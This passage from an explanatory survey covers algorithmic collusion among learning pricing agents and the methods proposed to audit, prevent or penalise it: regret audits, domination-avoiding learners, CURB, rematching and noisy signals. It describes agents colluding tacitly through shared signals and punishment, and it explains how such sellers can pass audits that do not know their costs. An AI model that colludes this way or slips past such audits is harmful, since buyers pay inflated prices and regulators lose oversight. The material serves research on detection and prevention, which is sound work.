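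R = (1/T) Σ max Σ [ uₜ(p′) − uₜ(p) ]

The outer sum is over the prices p that the seller charged, the maximum is over alternative prices p′, and the inner sum is over the rounds in which the seller charged p. A competitive seller's regret should approach zero.

In Calvano and colleagues' market, a seller that always charges the monopoly price against a rival doing the same could have earned 0.075 more profit per period by charging 1.66. This difference, called regret, reveals the high price whether coupling or fear of punishment causes it. The calculation treats the rival's prices as fixed, so a seller's fear of a price war does not reduce its regret.

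The seller's own records can be used to estimate the missing profits if its algorithm sometimes varies its price and logs the probability of each choice. Suppose it charges 1.66 in 5 per cent of rounds, chosen at random. Dividing the total profit from those rounds by 0.05, and then by the total number of rounds, estimates the average profit per round the seller would have earned by charging 1.66 throughout. This method requires some experimentation and a lot of data. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) relaxes the original requirement that sellers try every price.

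The auditor usually doesn't know the seller's costs, so a seller passes if its prices make sense for some plausible cost. A seller can therefore charge much more than its true cost justifies and still pass. In the same market, a price of 1.92 would be the best reply for a seller whose cost was about 1.53 instead of 1. Experiments in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* confirm that a regulator who knows very little about costs may fail to detect high prices. Hartline and colleagues also accept that a seller could pass by ignoring information that would have led it to charge less.

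The test deliberately allows sellers to respond to the same information. For example, hotels in a business district can all charge more on weekdays, when they know demand is higher. But because it allows this, the test also passes some harmful uses of a shared signal. In the heads-or-tails game, two teammates who follow a secret coin have no regret, because either would do worse by not matching the other. They pass the test even though the coin doubles their winnings at the opponent's expense.

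Replacing the signal, as described earlier, can reveal that the teammates depend on it. This test requires control over what the agents receive or compute, and agents with several interchangeable signals may hardly react to losing one. The test also cannot show that the coordination is harmful, since a rescue team might depend on a shared signal as much as a cartel does.

### Changing the game

Foxabbott and colleagues propose preventing collusion by intervening in the game the agents play, and give theoretical and experimental support for three such interventions. An intervention works only if it removes the colluders' gain. In heads or tails, for example, a designer could make the teammates' coin useless by showing it to the opponent. But the same change would ruin a legitimate partnership, such as that of the two defenders in bridge.

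Online marketplaces can change sellers' incentives by deciding which sellers buyers see. Sivachandran and Paleja tested two rules for doing this on Q-learning sellers in Calvano and colleagues' market. One gave prominence according to current prices, and the other also considered past prices. The sellers trained under a rule and then competed without it. Their profit index was 0.07 after the simpler rule and 0.04 after the other, compared with 0.88 for sellers trained without either. Under the simpler rule, though, one seller ended up charging 1.72 on average and the other 1.45. Such rules also need a platform with the power to impose them. The results don't show how well a rule works while in force, because the sellers competed without it.

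### Learning rules that lead to competitive prices

Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, define a broad class of learners that end up charging competitive prices in certain markets. An action a is "δ-dominated" at time t if some other action a′ would have earned more in nearly every round so far:

number of rounds in which a earned at least as much as a′ ≤ δt

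A domination-avoiding learner eventually almost never takes dominated actions. More exactly, for every ε there is a δ such that, in the long run, the learner takes δ-dominated actions in at most a fraction ε of rounds.

If all players learn this way, they rule out bad actions step by step. In Calvano and colleagues' market, sellers can charge at most about 1.97. The best reply to that price is 1.68, so charging 1.68 earns more than charging any higher price, whatever the rival does. Once both sellers have almost stopped charging more than 1.68, the best reply to the highest remaining price is 1.56, and charging more than that starts to earn less in nearly every round. The upper limit then falls to 1.51, 1.49 and so on towards the competitive price of 1.47.

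Nisan and Zerah prove that two identical sellers in this kind of market end up within two price steps of the competitive price almost all the time, so finer steps would tighten the guarantee. With the steps of about 0.04 that Calvano and colleagues used, the theorem would still allow both sellers to charge 1.55, which gives a profit index of about 0.27.

Many standard methods belong to the class:

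- Fictitious play always chooses the best reply to the rivals' past behaviour.
- Mean-based learners avoid actions whose average reward has been lower than another's.
- Learners with vanishing calibrated regret, the quantity in Hartline and colleagues' audit, also qualify.
- So do versions of these methods that run a separate copy for each of a finite number of situations, such as each pair of past prices.

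A weaker standard, external regret, only requires a learner to do about as well as the best single price in hindsight. Nisan and Zerah show that this isn't enough by constructing learners that meet the standard but still reach arbitrarily high prices in a market where buyers must buy from one of the two sellers.

Q-learning with foresight falls outside the domination-avoiding class. A seller using it can learn to forgo the immediate profit from a price cut because the cut would lead to a price war, whereas a domination-avoiding seller cannot give up profit now for a later reward. Nisan and Zerah see this as the main reason cleverer agents could still collude. Some learners without foresight must also fall outside the class, because Banchio and Mantegazza's players cooperated even when they counted only the current reward.

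Designers who want this guarantee would have to give up beneficial cooperation. Domination-avoiding agents sharing a fishery would learn to fish at full effort, which gives the highest reward in any single step, until they had ruined the stock. The theorem also gives no estimate of how long sellers need to reach competitive prices, and it assumes that all sellers use domination-avoiding learning.

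One seller that changes its method can still make a difference in a large market. Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025), in *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, study N sellers whose strategies form an equilibrium. The cheapest seller gets all the buyers, and prices run from 0, the competitive level, to 1. If one seller with no more than the median profit switches to a rule with vanishing external regret, the average market price falls to at most about:

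(1 + ln N) / N

This is 0.85 with two sellers, 0.33 with ten and 0.06 with a hundred. The switch helps because the new rule guarantees its user a substantial share of the profit available at the market price. High prices would therefore make switching attractive, so the original strategies could not have been an equilibrium. If M sellers switch, the limit is M/e^(M−1), or about 0.09 for five sellers. These limits hold only if the other sellers keep their old strategies. If they can adapt to the switch, prices can stay high however many sellers there are.

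### Penalising retaliation

In September 2026, Sivachandran and Paleja proposed CURB, which changes how sellers learn so that they stop punishing price cuts. It compares the prices a seller charges after its rival has cut its price with those it charges otherwise, and subtracts a penalty from the seller's reward:

reward = profit − λ × ½ Σ | P(a | rival cut) − P(a | rival did not cut) |

where the sum runs over the seller's own possible prices a. A seller that always charges 1.54 after a cut and 1.78 otherwise pays the full penalty λ. A seller that charges the competitive price whatever happens pays nothing.

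Without punishment, the two sellers could still settle on always charging the monopoly price. CURB therefore also trains each seller on made-up experiences in which it undercuts the other, meets no retaliation and earns the profit the demand formula predicts. This may also counteract coupling, because it updates estimates for prices the seller has stopped trying.

Across 20 runs, CURB with λ = 0.2 lowered the profit index from 0.88 to 0.003. The penalty alone reduced collusion only partly, and the made-up experiences alone had little effect. In a forced-deviation test, sellers trained with the penalty alone no longer responded to a price cut, so their remaining high prices probably didn't depend on punishment. CURB also reduced collusion among sellers that used neural networks. With three sellers, the index came close to zero only when λ was 0.5.

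Sivachandran and Paleja prove that no arrangement based on punishment can be a stable end point of learning when there are two players and λ is large enough. By their formula, λ must exceed the full range of one-period profits, which in this market is about equal to the monopoly profit. Their experiments used a λ of at most half that, so the proof doesn't cover them.

CURB needs a definition of a price cut (here, a price below the recent median) and a good demand model for the made-up experiences. It could also penalise honest competition, since a seller often lowers its price when its rival does, even if it isn't trying to punish the rival. Sellers who profit from collusion would have no reason to adopt CURB unless a regulator or platform required it.

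### Changing partners and disturbing signals

Rematching agents with new partners or rivals makes it harder for them to adapt to one another. Arslan and colleagues' sellers earned less when they were rematched regularly, even when they couldn't see their rivals' prices. But a single change may not be enough, because Calvano and colleagues' sellers soon learned to collude with new rivals. Regular rematching is possible on a platform that decides which sellers compete for each buyer, but not in a town with only two petrol stations. It can also badly harm teams that rely on private conventions. In Hanabi, for example, such agents score poorly with partners they didn't train with.

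A designer could also remove the shared signal or add noise to it. In heads or tails, independently flipping each teammate's copy of a shared coin a tenth of the time would lower the team's average winnings from 0.50 to 0.41, the same as with the two noisy cameras. This removes only about a third of what the team gains over private coins. The same errors would make a useful signal such as a traffic light dangerous, because two cars would crash or both wait 18 per cent of the time.

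Evidence from markets is similar. The sellers in Sivachandran and Paleja's study, like those in Calzolari and colleagues', still colluded to some extent when they saw only a noisy market price. Removing a signal altogether can also do harm, since the same calendar that could help a cartel restrict its output helped the fishers in Danassis and colleagues' study protect their stock.

Inferred signals are harder to remove. An agent that no longer receives COLA's class as an input still has the observations it used to compute that class, so with more training it could learn to respond to the same features directly. Removing those observations would prevent this, but the agent may need them to do its job.

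### Blame when no agent sent a message

Even when an audit finds harmful coordination, it may be unclear who is responsible. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) points out that investigators of a human cartel can trace decisions to particular people, often using minutes or written agreements. With learning agents, it is extremely hard to tell which network weights or training episodes produced the outcome. Agents may also behave alike without coordinating, because they share training data or an environment, or have similar designs.

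Asking what would have happened without one of the agents doesn't always help. In Banchio and Mantegazza's investment game, replacing either player with one that updates both its estimates would end the cooperation. Each player is therefore necessary for the cooperation, although neither threatened the other or responded to its actions. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) adds that the same agent may be a colluder at one point in a game and a victim at another.

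The lack of messages also matters in law because, according to Hartline and colleagues, US courts now generally require evidence of an express agreement, and tacit collusion alone is not illegal. Their audit holds each seller responsible for its own regret, so it doesn't need to establish who coordinated with whom. A seller can pass regardless of what its rivals do, and two coupled sellers would each fail separately.

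This standard works for a seller that chose its own algorithm. If several sellers take their prices from one provider's model, they may have no way of knowing that its recommendations are correlated. Hartline and colleagues note that a third party already breaks the law if it coordinates sellers on an algorithm that it knows leads to high prices. The case is harder if the provider didn't know, and Idowu and colleagues warn that penalties could then fall unfairly on organisations for behaviour they never programmed. Penalties aimed at the agent itself are easy to escape, because a developer can slightly change the agent's weights and release it as a new one.
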